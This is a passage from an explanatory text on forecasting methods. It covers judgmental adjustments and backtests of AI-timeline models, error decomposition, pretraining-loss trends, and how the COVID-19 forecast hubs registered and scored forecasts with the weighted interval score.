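Lifland's new model gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder, but he published a forecast of mid-2032. He also moved his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. His main reason was that the model probably contained mistakes and omissions he did not know about. He also thought that a shortage of training data might slow progress more than the model allowed. Kokotajlo pushed his own forecast back from 2029 to 2030 and widened its range at both ends.

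A modeller who knows that something is missing from a model and publishes the unadjusted figure is giving a forecast they don't believe. Lifland moved the old model's median from December 2028 to 2030 for this reason, and the model's faults turned out to have made the date too early. Adjusting a model's output like this can still look like a way to get the preferred answer, and titotal's complaint about the AI 2027 forecast was partly that judgment had overridden a fitted curve without readers noticing.

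An adjustment is easiest to defend when it accounts for something specific that the model leaves out. Lifland's adjustment for data does this, because the model assumes that data will improve in step with algorithms and he could explain why data might not. Such an adjustment also has to avoid double counting. If slow progress in data has already lowered the measured growth of horizons, the model's result includes some of the delay.

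An adjustment for unknown errors is harder to justify. Unknown errors are a good reason to widen the range, but they don't show which way to move the median. Correcting the AI 2027 model made its forecast later, while correcting Davidson's Full Takeoff Model made its forecast about ten years earlier. The best argument for moving later is that projects usually meet unforeseen obstacles that add time. For takeoff, Lifland adjusted towards faster progress. He raised the chance that AI would go from the Automated Coder to superintelligence within three years from the model's 43% to 60%, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. He thought this outweighed the unknown errors, which would again point towards slower progress. Both adjustments are reasonable, but neither follows from the model, and another forecaster could reverse them.

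Readers can judge such choices only if forecasters publish, at a minimum, the model's own result next to the adjusted one, along with who made the change, when, how large it was and why. Lifland and Kokotajlo did most of this, and Lifland also listed the adjustments he had considered. Forecasters could usefully add what evidence would reverse each adjustment. Anyone who later scores both figures can then see whether judgment improved on the model.

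Kokotajlo's note shows why the record should also cover information that the forecaster holds back. He wrote in December that he had private information pointing to earlier dates, and that he expected to move his forecast earlier when he revisited the question in the following months. Someone who expects to move a forecast earlier should already have done so. By the next update his median was mid-2028, and a government adviser who had relied on the December figure would have been using a date that Kokotajlo already expected to change.

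Chin and colleagues described a related problem in COVID-19 research, where modellers usually do not register their plans in advance and so can try several equations and publish the one whose result they like. An easy remedy is for the team to list the equations it will fit and the inputs it will vary before seeing the results, and then report all of them. Flaxman's readers would then have seen the movement model alongside the one used to credit lockdown, and AI 2027's readers would have seen how the date changed with α.

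## Testing a model against the past

Changing a model's assumptions shows the different forecasts it can produce, and past data can help show which of them to trust. In a backtest, an evaluator runs the model with only the information available at some earlier date and compares its forecast with what happened next.

### How a backtest works

The checker first picks a past date and has the model forecast from it using only the data as they stood then, the definitions then in force, and input values that somebody could have known at the time. The checker compares the forecast with the outcome and with a naive baseline, such as "nothing will change" or "the recent trend will continue". A model that can't beat such a baseline adds nothing for that use. The checker then moves the date forward and repeats the test, because a model may do well on a single date by luck. Errors need to be reported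 separately for each distance into the future, because a model can be good at two weeks and useless at twelve.

AI time horizons provide a small worked example. In March 2025, METR estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon at about an hour. METR's long-run trend showed horizons doubling every seven months, while AI 2027, published in April, used a doubling time of 4.5 months for the 80% horizon. Extending both rates from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release gives the following forecasts for two later models.

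| Forecast made in April 2025 | GPT-5 (August 2025) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Doubling every 7 months | 1.7 hours | 3.1 hours |
| Doubling every 4.5 months | 2.3 hours | 5.8 hours |
| METR's measurement | 2.3 hours | About 12 hours (5.3 to 66) |

Both trends were more accurate than a forecast of no change, and the faster trend was more accurate than the slower one. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) quote METR's forecast, based on the seven-month doubling time, that within five years AI would automate many software tasks that take people a month. If the 50% horizon starts at 12 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, the rate METR estimated in November 2026, it reaches a working month in the spring of 2027, about three years ahead of that forecast.

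### What can mislead the checker

Revisions to the data can distort a backtest. METR measured Opus 4.6 on its revised set of tasks, which had raised GPT-5's horizon from 138 to 214 minutes. Cutting Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon in the same proportion gives just under 8 hours. The seven-month trend's prediction is still too low by a factor of 2.5, but the 4.5-month trend now misses by only about a quarter. A strict backtest would use one version of the tasks throughout.

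Hindsight is harder to remove, because it gets into the design of the model as well as its inputs. Epoch AI's expanding-window test from April 2026 is more careful than most. Epoch took four measures of AI ability and fitted eight curves to the early data for each, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. It measured how far each curve missed later results, added one more observation, and fitted the curves again. It recorded errors for the next model and for everything within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months, having chosen the six-month error in advance as the main measure. It also dropped observations to see whether the ranking of the curves changed.

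A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, performed best on three of the four measures. For METR's time horizons, however, the test began with data up to January 2024, before any developer had released a reasoning model, so nobody then would have thought to give such models their own line. The parameters were fitted only to data from before each test date, but the idea of using two lines came from 2026. Several of the smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, and Epoch's analysts concluded that they could not determine a precise growth rate.

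The last problem is a shortage of data. METR's March 2025 trend had 11 points. titotal counted six parameters in a simplified version of the AI 2027 horizon equation that included the effect of AI on research, and about nine in the full version. A curve with six parameters needs at least seven points for a meaningful fit. That leaves four dates from which to test it, and the forecasts from those dates largely cover the same later models. METR fitted a plain exponential, which has two parameters. However, its March 2025 report also suggested that growth had sped up since 2024, and according to *METR Time Horizons*, that suggestion was based on six points. It turned out to be right, but backtesting could not have established it at the time.

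### Seven models of COVID-19 deaths

COVID-19 modellers had far more data. Friedman, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models*, screened 386 public models and found only seven that they could test across countries. Most of the others had no dated public copies of their forecasts, so nobody could establish what they had forecast or when. One of the seven models came from the team's own employer, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), but the team published its data and code so that others could check the comparison.

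The team first shifted each forecast to match the reported death toll on its release date, because modellers had used different counts. It then calculated the median absolute percentage error, the typical size of a miss as a share of the true number. For forecasts from October 2020, the error in total deaths was 1.0% after one week and 26.9% after twelve. At six weeks, every model was within 15%. At twelve weeks, the University of Southern California's model had the lowest error, at 23.7%, followed by IHME's at 24.6%. MIT's had the highest, at 36.4%.

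These figures make the forecasts look more accurate than they are, because total deaths include everyone who died before the forecast. Suppose a country has had 20,000 deaths and is losing 500 people a week. A forecast of no further deaths would be only 13% too low after six weeks. Friedman's team also calculated errors in weekly deaths, which are a harder test.

The models were less useful for predicting when daily deaths would peak. The typical forecast was off by 8 days when made one week before the peak and by 29 days when made eight weeks before. The forecasts tended to put the peak about a week too early.

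Accuracy also depended on the season. The models largely agreed about June to August 2020, then split over whether winter would bring more deaths. A draft of the study with the same title (Friedman, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reported that six-week forecasts from July missed by 6.3% in high-income countries. For October's forecasts, the published article reports errors of 11.4% in high-income countries and 29.8% in Eastern Europe and Central Asia. Three of the models' worldwide forecasts were 9% to 10% too low. A government that chose its model on the summer's results would have had no evidence of how that model would perform in winter.

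Error figures can differ even for the same month. The draft gives an error of 34.8% for July's six-week forecasts in sub-Saharan Africa, while the published article gives 24.7%. One likely reason is that the article's main results leave out models whose teams had stopped updating them. Changes to a model also make its scores harder to interpret. IHME replaced its method twice in the spring of 2020, so a single score for "the IHME model" would have combined three different methods.

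The largest errors came from assuming that growth would continue. In June 2020, an Imperial model, separate from CovidSim, overestimated total deaths six weeks ahead by a median of 227%. Epidemic equations easily produce rapid doubling, but when deaths rise, people stay at home and governments impose rules, and few models included that response.

A backtest can also check the ranges around a forecast. *COVID-19 mortality dynamics* tested a method that forecast deaths in a European country by combining the earlier curves of places further into the epidemic, such as Italy and the Chinese province of Hubei. The test used only the data up to each of several successive dates between 31 March and 19 April 2020. After ten days, about 80% of the observed values fell inside ranges that should have held 95% of them, so values fell outside the ranges about four times as often as the method implied.

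### Running AI 2027 backwards

titotal's backward run of the AI 2027 program, which exposed its interpolation error, was a rough backtest. In the program, AI speeds up algorithmic research by a factor that depends on p, the progress made since the simulation's start in 2025:

V = m₀ · (m₁/m₀)^(p/P)

Here m₀ is the factor at the start (about 1.1), m₁ is the factor when the superhuman coder arrives, and P is the total progress needed to get there. All speeds are relative to 2024. The program averages V with 1 because AI does not speed up the growth of computing power, and this average determines daily progress.

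The equation can also be applied to years before 2025 by giving p negative values. titotal did this and got a speed of about 0.6 for 2022, which would make progress in early 2025 two-thirds faster than in 2022, though Jurkovic had put the gain from AI tools at 30% at most. Further back, V falls towards zero and the average towards 0.5, so in the model, research in the distant past ran at half speed simply because AI was not yet helping. titotal found that the equation could give speeds of 1 in 2022 and 1.1 in 2025 only if the final factor was about 1.17, which would mean that the superhuman coder hardly sped up research at all.

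With the forecasters' correction, which interpolates only the gain from AI, the equation becomes

V = 1 + (m₀ − 1) · ((m₁ − 1)/(m₀ − 1))^(p/P)

In the past this approaches 1, so in the corrected model AI gives almost no help in 2022 and 10% in 2025, which is compatible with Jurkovic's estimate. But a backward run can confirm little, because the forecast depends on the final factor, and the corrected equation gives sensible values for 2022 whether that factor is 3 or 30.

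The estimate titotal used for comparison was itself a judgment. In METR's randomised trial, AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced open-source developers down. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes new data suggesting that later models speed developers up materially, but adds that the trial method had become unreliable. The trial does not refute a starting factor of 1.1, because open-source developers are not researchers at AI companies. But backtesting a speed-up model requires a series of such measurements, and very few exist.

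### Wrong inputs or a wrong model

A forecast can fail because its inputs were wrong or because the model responded wrongly to them. If x is the input the modeller assumed, x* the input that occurred, f the model and y the outcome, then

f(x) − y = [f(x) − f(x*)] + [f(x*) − y]

Part of a forecast's error comes from its inputs, and part comes from the model's response to them. Calculating the two separately requires a conditional rerun, which means running the old model on the input values that actually occurred.

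The best-known example comes from climate science. In 2020, Zeke Hausfather and colleagues examined 17 projections of global warming published between 1970 and 2007 and found that ten matched the observed temperatures. Each projection also depended on guesses about future emissions, which climate models are not built to predict. The team therefore compared how much warming each model produced per unit of radiative forcing, the change in the Earth's energy balance that greenhouse gases and other influences cause. This gives much the same information as rerunning the old programs, and on this test 14 of the 17 matched. James Hansen's main scenario from 1988 overestimated warming by about half, mostly because emissions of methane and chlorofluorocarbons grew less than he assumed, but his model's response to emissions was close to correct.

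The first half of this test can be run on Davidson's Full Takeoff Model. Computing power and algorithms have both improved faster than he assumed, and updating those inputs moved the model's median from around 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s. The input error therefore shifted the median by about ten years.

Nobody can calculate the second bracket, because full automation has not happened. Hausfather's team had decades of thermometer readings, but updating the takeoff model has only replaced one forecast with another. The model does allow an earlier check, because Davidson's median takeoff lasts about three years. If full automation is due in 2030, AI that could automate a fifth of cognitive tasks should exist around 2027.

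Cotra's 2020 report has a similar record. Later reviews trace much of its error to algorithmic progress. She assumed that the computation needed for a given level of performance would halve every two to three years, while Epoch AI later estimated about eight months for language models. Halving every two and a half years adds 0.12 orders of magnitude a year to effective compute, and halving every eight months adds 0.45. For example, a gap of thirteen orders of magnitude that shrinks by half an order a year from 2020 closes in 2046. If only the algorithmic part of that rate changes, from 0.12 to 0.45, the gap shrinks by 0.83 orders a year and closes in about 2036.

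Such a rerun cannot establish that Cotra's headline date of 2050 was twenty years too late. An AI transformation on the scale of the Industrial Revolution has not yet occurred, so that judgment compares her date with what forecasters now expect. We can already observe the error in her assumption about algorithms.

Older compute-based forecasts have the same ambiguity. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec compared computers with the human brain and predicted human-level AI by 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, each predicted the late 2020s. Only the 2010 date has passed, and that prediction failed. Supporters of the method count the overall record as surprisingly good, since most experts at the time expected much later dates or none. But the remaining predictions look good because they resemble current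 forecasts, which partly use the same method.

### Counting models above a legal threshold

Compute forecasts can also be tested on how well they predict the number of models that will cross the thresholds in laws, which regulators need to know. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, 2025) forecasts this number by extrapolating the total computation that developers use for training and assuming that they will keep dividing it among large and small models much as before. Its 90% ranges for the end of 2028 are 103 to 306 models above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26 FLOP.

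The forecast cannot be scored until 2028, but its implied path can be compared with the count so far. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP. From there, the count had to grow by 42% to 94% a year to end inside the forecast range. That is far slower than the growth since March 2023, when GPT-4 became the first widely known model above the threshold. But growth from a single model is always fast at first, so this is weak evidence that the forecast is too low.

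The 2028 forecast could miss for several reasons. Total training compute may grow faster or slower than Kumar and Manning expected, which would be an input error. Developers may concentrate their chips on fewer, larger runs than the model assumes, which would be an error in the model. The count may also be wrong, because most developers do not publish their training compute and analysts could disagree about whether a model crosses the threshold. The count also depends on whether two products built from one pretrained model are treated as one model or two.

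Kumar and Manning also forecast how many models a relative threshold would capture, if it covered every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. The median forecast is 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, whereas the number crossing a fixed threshold rises every year. Because the relative threshold rises with the largest run, a regulator with a fixed staff can plan around it even if the forecast of total compute is wrong.

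### The 2026 break in pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI published data that allow a much closer test of how computation turns into progress. Large language models first learn to predict the next token, or fragment of text, in a stage called pretraining. Pretraining loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. Perplexity is the exponential of this loss. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed perplexity as a shared measure of progress that could inform safety standards across companies. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that publishing the figures gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood.

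Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. Two straight lines fitted to the data meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If loss is measured in natural logarithms, perplexity went from falling about 2% a year to falling about 14%.

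Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. They describe loss as

L = L₀ + A · C^(−k)

where C is effective compute, L₀ is a floor that no amount of compute can get below, and A and k are constants. If compute grows by the same factor every year, the part of the loss above the floor shrinks by the same percentage every year, so the annual fall gets smaller. With 0.30 above the floor and a 10% reduction each year, loss falls by 0.030 in the first year, 0.027 in the second and 0.024 in the third. An acceleration therefore requires effective compute to grow much faster than before, or the law to have changed.

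A backtest on the data up to 2025 would have given no warning of the break. Extending the old line by nine months from February 2026 gives a fall of about 0.02, while the new line gives a fall of about 0.12. However, the analysts located the break after seeing the data, and the steeper line covers less than a year.

Part of the pattern may come from the measurement. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, with GPT-4o, and that the figures may not correct for the change. If the new tokenizer cuts the same text into fewer tokens, each one is harder to predict and loss per token rises, even if the model is no worse. This could have hidden some progress in 2024, but it would not explain a steep fall in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the whole pattern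 is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, since OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out sample is small.

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a series of forum posts, offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, codenamed Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied a backlog of ordinary human research and then used computing power it already had. gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud from the model behind GPT-6.2 Astra, long enough for another large training run, and thinks METR should have treated this account as the default explanation.

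Pachocki expects further acceleration. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), he thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms, with AI contributing, could come as early as 2027. The fast decline should end once the backlog and the spare chips run out if OpenAI was catching up, but it should continue or steepen if AI is speeding up the research. For now gw's catch-up account is simpler, because it relies on events that OpenAI staff have described and needs no new mechanism. A forecaster who builds the 2026 rate into a takeoff model is assuming that this account is wrong.

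Loss is also an incomplete guide to what a model can do. In December, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's loss curve and wrote that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). But loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise solving problems and writing code. Lorica gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

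This matters for compute-anchored models, which convert computation into ability. OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed over the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and Mowshowitz concludes that nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later stages of training and the move to reasoning models. A model that predicted ability from pretraining alone would have forecast stagnation while time horizons were doubling about every four months. In a conditional rerun, its response would have been wrong even with the right inputs.

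Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured how much progress a forecasting model misses if it tracks only pretraining. He compared reasoning models with public weights that had equal perplexity before reinforcement learning. Their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index still rose 52% as fast as those of the best public models, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%. He is unsure whether the figure applies to the leading companies' private models. If it does, a forecasting model that tracks only pretraining misses about half of the progress.

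## Registering and scoring forecasts: the COVID-19 forecast hubs

A forecast published before the outcome and left unchanged cannot be influenced by hindsight, as a backtest can. Few COVID-19 teams kept dated public copies of their forecasts, which is the main reason Friedman's team could test so few models. The forecast hubs kept these records for the teams and scored them all the same way.

### From submission to publication

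A laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst opened the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub in April 2020, in partnership with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). For the first month, its staff copied forecasts from teams' websites and converted them to a common format. From May, the teams had to do this themselves. *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* describes the procedure, which organisers in Germany, Poland and the rest of Europe later adapted.

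Every target had a fixed definition. A "one week ahead" death forecast submitted between 6 and 12 October 2020 was for the rise in Johns Hopkins University's cumulative death count between Saturday 10 October and Saturday 17 October. Teams could forecast deaths up to 20 weeks ahead and cases up to 8.

Teams gave each death forecast as 23 quantiles. A quantile of 400 at the 90% level means the team sees a 90% chance of 400 deaths or fewer. The middle quantile is the median, and the other 22 pair up into 11 ranges, which should contain the outcome from 10% of the time for the narrowest to 98% for the widest. Case forecasts needed only seven quantiles because they also covered more than 3,000 counties. The format works equally well for a state with five deaths a week and one with a thousand. However, it records each week separately, so nobody can use it to calculate a team's probability that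 deaths will peak within the month.

Teams uploaded their files to a public GitHub repository, where a program rejected any with the wrong quantile levels, mismatched dates or a forecast date more than two days old. The organisers never rejected a forecast because of its values or its authors' background. A team that found a bug could replace its forecast if it stated publicly that the new version used only data available at the original deadline. The archive kept both versions. In the main evaluation of death forecasts, 6% of the submissions had arrived or changed more than 24 hours after the deadline, and the evaluators had to trust that those teams had not used later data.

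Each team also had to name one primary model in advance, and only primary models entered the evaluations. Without this rule, a team could have submitted ten variants and later advertised the one that happened to do best. The Hub saved successive versions of the death and case counts, so anyone checking a forecast later can see which counts the team could have used.

The Hub added two models of its own, a baseline and an ensemble. The baseline used the latest weekly count as its median forecast for every coming week and set its uncertainty ranges from the size of past week-to-week changes. The ensemble combined the eligible submissions into one forecast, which the CDC published every week. By May 2022, the archive held more than 92 million numbers. Outsiders have since used it to study questions the organisers had not planned for, as in *Auditing the fairness of the US COVID-19 forecast hub's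 case prediction models*.

The Hub did not collect model code, and it limited the required description of each team's methods to 200 characters. Readers can therefore use the archive to see which models forecast well, but they can rarely tell why.

### The weighted interval score

A forecast that a state will have between zero and a million deaths is always right and never useful, so a score for ranges has to reward both accuracy and narrowness. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain the one the hubs use. Take a range from l to u that should contain the outcome y with probability 1 − α. Its interval score is

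IS_α = (u − l) + (2/α) · max(l − y, 0) + (2/α) · max(y − u, 0)

The first term is the width of the range. The other two are penalties for outcomes below and above it. For a 90% range, α is 0.1, so each death by which the outcome misses the range adds 20 points to the score. For a 50% range, each adds 4.

The factor 2/α encourages forecasters to report the range they believe. Raising the top of a 90% range by one death adds 1 point for width but removes 20 penalty points whenever the outcome lies above the range. Raising it therefore improves the expected score as long as the chance of such an outcome is more than 1 in 20, which is the chance that a 90% range is supposed to leave above its top. Statisticians call a score proper if forecasters can expect their best result by reporting what they believe.

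The weighted interval score (WIS) combines K ranges with the median m:

WIS = [ ½ · |y − m| + Σ (α_k/2) · IS_α_k ] / (K + ½)

The US Hub used K = 11 for deaths. The score is in the same unit as the data, and lower is better. If a forecaster gives only a median, the score equals the absolute error.

Suppose two forecasters both expect 100 deaths next week, and each gives two ranges.

| | Narrow forecast | Wide forecast |
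|---|---|---|
| Median | 100 | 100 |
| 50% range | 95 to 105 | 75 to 125 |
| 90% range | 90 to 110 | 40 to 160 |
| WIS if 120 people die | 15.4 | 11.4 |
| WIS if 102 people die | 1.8 | 7.8 |

If 120 people die, the narrow forecast's 50% range scores 10 + 4 × 15 = 70, and its 90% range scores 20 + 20 × 10 = 220. Its WIS is (10 + 0.25 × 70 + 0.05 × 220) / 2.5 = 15.4. Both of the wide forecast's ranges contain the outcome, so they score only their widths, 50 and 120, and its WIS is (10 + 12.5 + 6) / 2.5 = 11.4. The two medians missed by the same amount, so the difference in WIS comes from the ranges. The narrow forecast scores better only when the number of deaths is between 85 and 115. One week isn't enough to tell which forecaster judged the uncertainty better, so the hubs average the score over many weeks and places.

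The WIS is still the de facto standard in epidemic forecasting, according to *EpiFlow* (2026). The main alternative is the logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability that a forecast gave to the exact outcome. Bracher and colleagues compare the two using a count that turns out to be 190 and two forecasts of it, one with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, the other with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 27. The first gets the better logarithmic score, because its longer tail made 190 slightly less improbable. The second gets the better WIS (88 against 104, where lower is better), because its quantiles were closer to 190. A hospital that prepared enough beds for all but the worst 5% of outcomes would have had 128 under the second forecast and 118 under the first. Bracher and colleagues thought the WIS better suited to such decisions, but accepted that the logarithmic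 score may be more appropriate where a single badly misguided forecast would do great harm.

### How the US death forecasts did

*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer et al., 2022) scored 28 models on forecasts made over 79 weeks, from late April 2020 to late October 2021. To qualify, a model needed complete forecasts for at least 60% of those weeks.

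The models had missed different weeks, and a team that skipped the winter wave would have had easier targets. To correct for this, the evaluators compared models in pairs. For each pair, they divided one model's average score by the other's, using only the targets both had forecast. They then took the geometric mean of all the ratios involving a given model and divided it by the baseline's result to get the model's relative WIS. A model with a relative WIS of 0.75 has a quarter less error than the baseline.

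Eighteen of the 28 models scored below 1. The evaluators also reported coverage, the share of outcomes that fell inside a model's ranges. Coverage should be 50% for the 50% ranges and 95% for the 95% ranges. Six of the models show how the measures differ.

| Model | Relative WIS | Relative error of the point forecast | Coverage of 50% ranges | Coverage of 95% ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 0.61 | 0.66 | 53% | 90% |
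| UMass-MechBayes | 0.63 | 0.67 | 56% | 93% |
| UCSD_NEU-DeepGLEAM | 0.83 | 0.78 | 70% | 91% |
| Hub baseline | 1.00 | 1.00 | 51% | 88% |
| Covid19Sim-Simulator | 1.02 | 0.85 | 11% | 34% |
| UCLA-SuEIR | 1.37 | 1.21 | 9% | 31% |

The baseline's coverage was among the best of all the models even though it always predicted that nothing would change, so a model can have good coverage while providing very little information about the future. Covid19Sim-Simulator's point forecasts were 15% better than the baseline's, but its ranges were so narrow that it scored slightly worse overall. An official who looked only at its central line would have thought it a good model, and one who planned for the top of its 95% range would often have planned for too few deaths.

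Forecasts four weeks ahead had about 76% more error than forecasts one week ahead. The baseline's error grew even faster, so the models' advantage over it was larger for forecasts further ahead. Eleven models beat the baseline on average score at one week, and 19 did at four weeks. Only two teams forecast all fifty states 20 weeks ahead, and their errors were 2.9 to 4 times as large as at one week. Most of that increase came from outcomes above the forecast ranges, because the models had not allowed enough for a new wave.

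Forecasts were less accurate than average in the weeks that mattered most. Models forecast too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. During waves in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% ranges contained the outcome less than 80% of the time. In early December 2020, as the winter wave grew, the ensemble made its worst four-week forecasts of the whole period, and 15 of the other 26 models did better.

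Cramer and colleagues warn against scoring models only on such turning points, because a model that predicts a surge every week will look accurate if the checker examines only the weeks before surges. Judging AI forecasters by whether they foresaw one sudden advance has the same problem. A fair test also counts the advances they predicted that did not happen.

### Case forecasts and the CDC's decision

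Forecasts of COVID-19 cases were often unreliable, although they should have been more useful than forecasts of deaths because people test positive weeks before they die. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 9.7 million case forecasts made one to four weeks ahead between July 2020 and December 2021. At state level, only 7 of 22 models beat the baseline. No model's 50% prediction intervals contained more than 36% of outcomes at any geographic scale, from county to national.

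The forecasts failed most often in periods of rapid change. During the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, fewer than half of the actual outcomes fell within the 95% ranges. The baseline never predicts a rise, but it outscored most teams while cases were rising because its ranges were wide enough to include one. The forecasts were also worse for counties than for states, though local officials had the most use for local forecasts.

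Deaths were easier to forecast than cases partly because people who would die three weeks later had often already tested positive, and 24 of the 28 models in the death evaluation used case counts as an input. Case forecasters had no such early signal. The death models' scores are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that the models could predict the course of an epidemic. Changes in case definitions and testing also made reporting a problem, but Lopez and colleagues got essentially the same results after removing weeks with revised counts.

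The Hub scored the forecasts in real time, so the organisers could act on the results. In September 2021 they limited the main ensemble's case forecasts to one week ahead and its hospital forecasts to 14 days. On 22 December 2021, the CDC stopped publishing case forecasts. In the last set it posted, reported cases fell outside the 95% prediction interval in most locations at every forecast horizon, because Omicron was spreading faster than almost any model had allowed for.

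If the CDC had instead published ranges wide enough to cover Omicron, officials would have learned little more than that cases might rise a lot. Lopez and colleagues concluded that case forecasts were too unreliable to use alone but might still help alongside other indicators. Because someone had kept a record of the forecasts' performance, the CDC could withdraw them on that basis, which public bodies rarely do.

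The record of LNQ-ens1, the evaluation's best model for forecasting cases, can also mislead. Its operators stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, before the Delta wave, so nobody knows how it would have done in the two hardest periods that followed. It combined three machine-learning models, with weights that the operators adjusted by hand every week, and the short description in the archive doesn't make clear which of its parts made it good.

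### Other baselines and smaller places

Two other evaluations used different tests and reached similarly cautious conclusions. In 2023, Lauren White and colleagues at the California Department of Public Health checked archived county-level forecasts of the number of COVID-19 patients in hospital. The ranking of models varied from county to county and over time, so a county health officer who chose a model by its statewide score could easily have picked the wrong one for that county. Some individual models consistently beat the state's ensemble, which did worse in small counties, partly because fewer models covered them.

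In 2024, Aviral Chharia and colleagues published a comparison of the CDC's case models with two simple baselines in *Frontiers in Public Health*. About two-thirds of the models did worse than a forecast that cases would stay at their current level, and about one-third did worse than a straight-line continuation of the recent trend. The first result agrees with Lopez's finding that 15 of 22 models failed to beat the Hub's flat baseline. The two results also show that a model can pass against one baseline and fail against another. The team measured errors as a percentage of the reported count and did not score the ranges. This measure favors low forecasts, because a forecast that is too low can miss by at most 100%, while one that is too high can miss by any amount.

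### Scoring quantities that grow exponentially

The WIS also penalizes underestimates of exponential growth less than overestimates. Suppose a country's weekly cases will double twice in two weeks, from 1,000 to 4,000. A forecaster who expects one doubling predicts 2,000 and misses by 2,000, while one who expects three doublings predicts 8,000 and misses by 4,000. Both are off by one doubling, but the second forecaster's penalty is twice as large.

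Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, propose taking the logarithm of both the forecast and the outcome before calculating the score. If cases start at y₀ and grow at an average rate r for a time t, they reach y₀ · exp(rt). For a forecast based on a growth rate r̂, the absolute error after taking logarithms is

| log(y₀ · exp(r̂t)) − log(y₀ · exp(rt)) | = t · | r̂ − r |

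The starting level cancels out, leaving only the error in the growth rate multiplied by the time. Both forecasters in the example now miss by the same amount, 0.69. The score also now measures relative error, so a large country no longer dominates the average just because it has more cases.

Taking the logarithm of the ordinary score, instead of scoring the logarithms of the numbers, gives a score that is no longer proper. In a simulation by Bosse and colleagues, this gave better scores to ranges that were too narrow. Zero has no logarithm, so the usual remedy is to add 1 to every number, but the choice of 1 is arbitrary and affects how much weight small places get.

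Bosse and colleagues tested logarithmic scoring on forecasts from the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control started this hub in 2021 for 32 countries and used its ensemble in public communications, as *The influence of ensemble size and composition* describes. Seven models had submitted enough forecasts between March 2021 and December 2022 to be compared. The largest penalties came from predicting further growth after a peak on the ordinary scale, and from missing the start of a new wave while numbers were still low on the logarithmic scale. The ensemble ranked first on both scales, but the order of the other models changed. On the logarithmic scale, a model that often overshot ranked higher, and the baseline ranked lower because its wide ranges often reached down to zero.

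The appropriate scale depends on how the forecast will be used. A hospital manager needs to know how many beds short a forecast would have left the hospital, which is an absolute number. An official deciding when to warn the public cares about the start of a wave, when absolute numbers are small. Bosse and colleagues recommend reporting scores on both scales.

The choice of which data to leave out can also affect rankings. In the European comparison, the researchers removed about 13% of the weekly counts as anomalies, mostly following the hub's own labels. Evaluators who make such choices after seeing the scores can favour a model without intending to. The organisers of the German and Polish hub reduced this risk by registering their study in advance. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* covers 13 teams over ten weeks in late 2020 and reports that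 ensembles did well, especially on coverage, but did not clearly beat the individual models.

### People against models

The hubs accepted forecasts from any source, including people's own guesses. *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2022) used this to measure what epidemiological models add to human judgment. For 21 weeks from October 2020, volunteers forecast each target on a website by setting a median and a spread. The researchers averaged the volunteers' quantiles, submitted the result to the hub, and compared it with an ensemble of, on average, five other models from the hub.

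For cases, the human crowd beat the ensemble at every distance from one to four weeks ahead. At two weeks, it scored 0.89 relative to the ensemble, or 11% less error. For deaths two weeks ahead, it scored 1.26, or 26% more error. The researchers' own simple model of infections scored 1.40 for cases. Because it extended the latest growth rate, it kept forecasting growth when cases in Germany peaked in November. The volunteers adapted faster, possibly because they knew that Germany had announced a partial lockdown on 2 November and tightened its testing criteria nine days later. Forecasting deaths depends more on calculating the delays between infection, test and death, which a program does better than a person.

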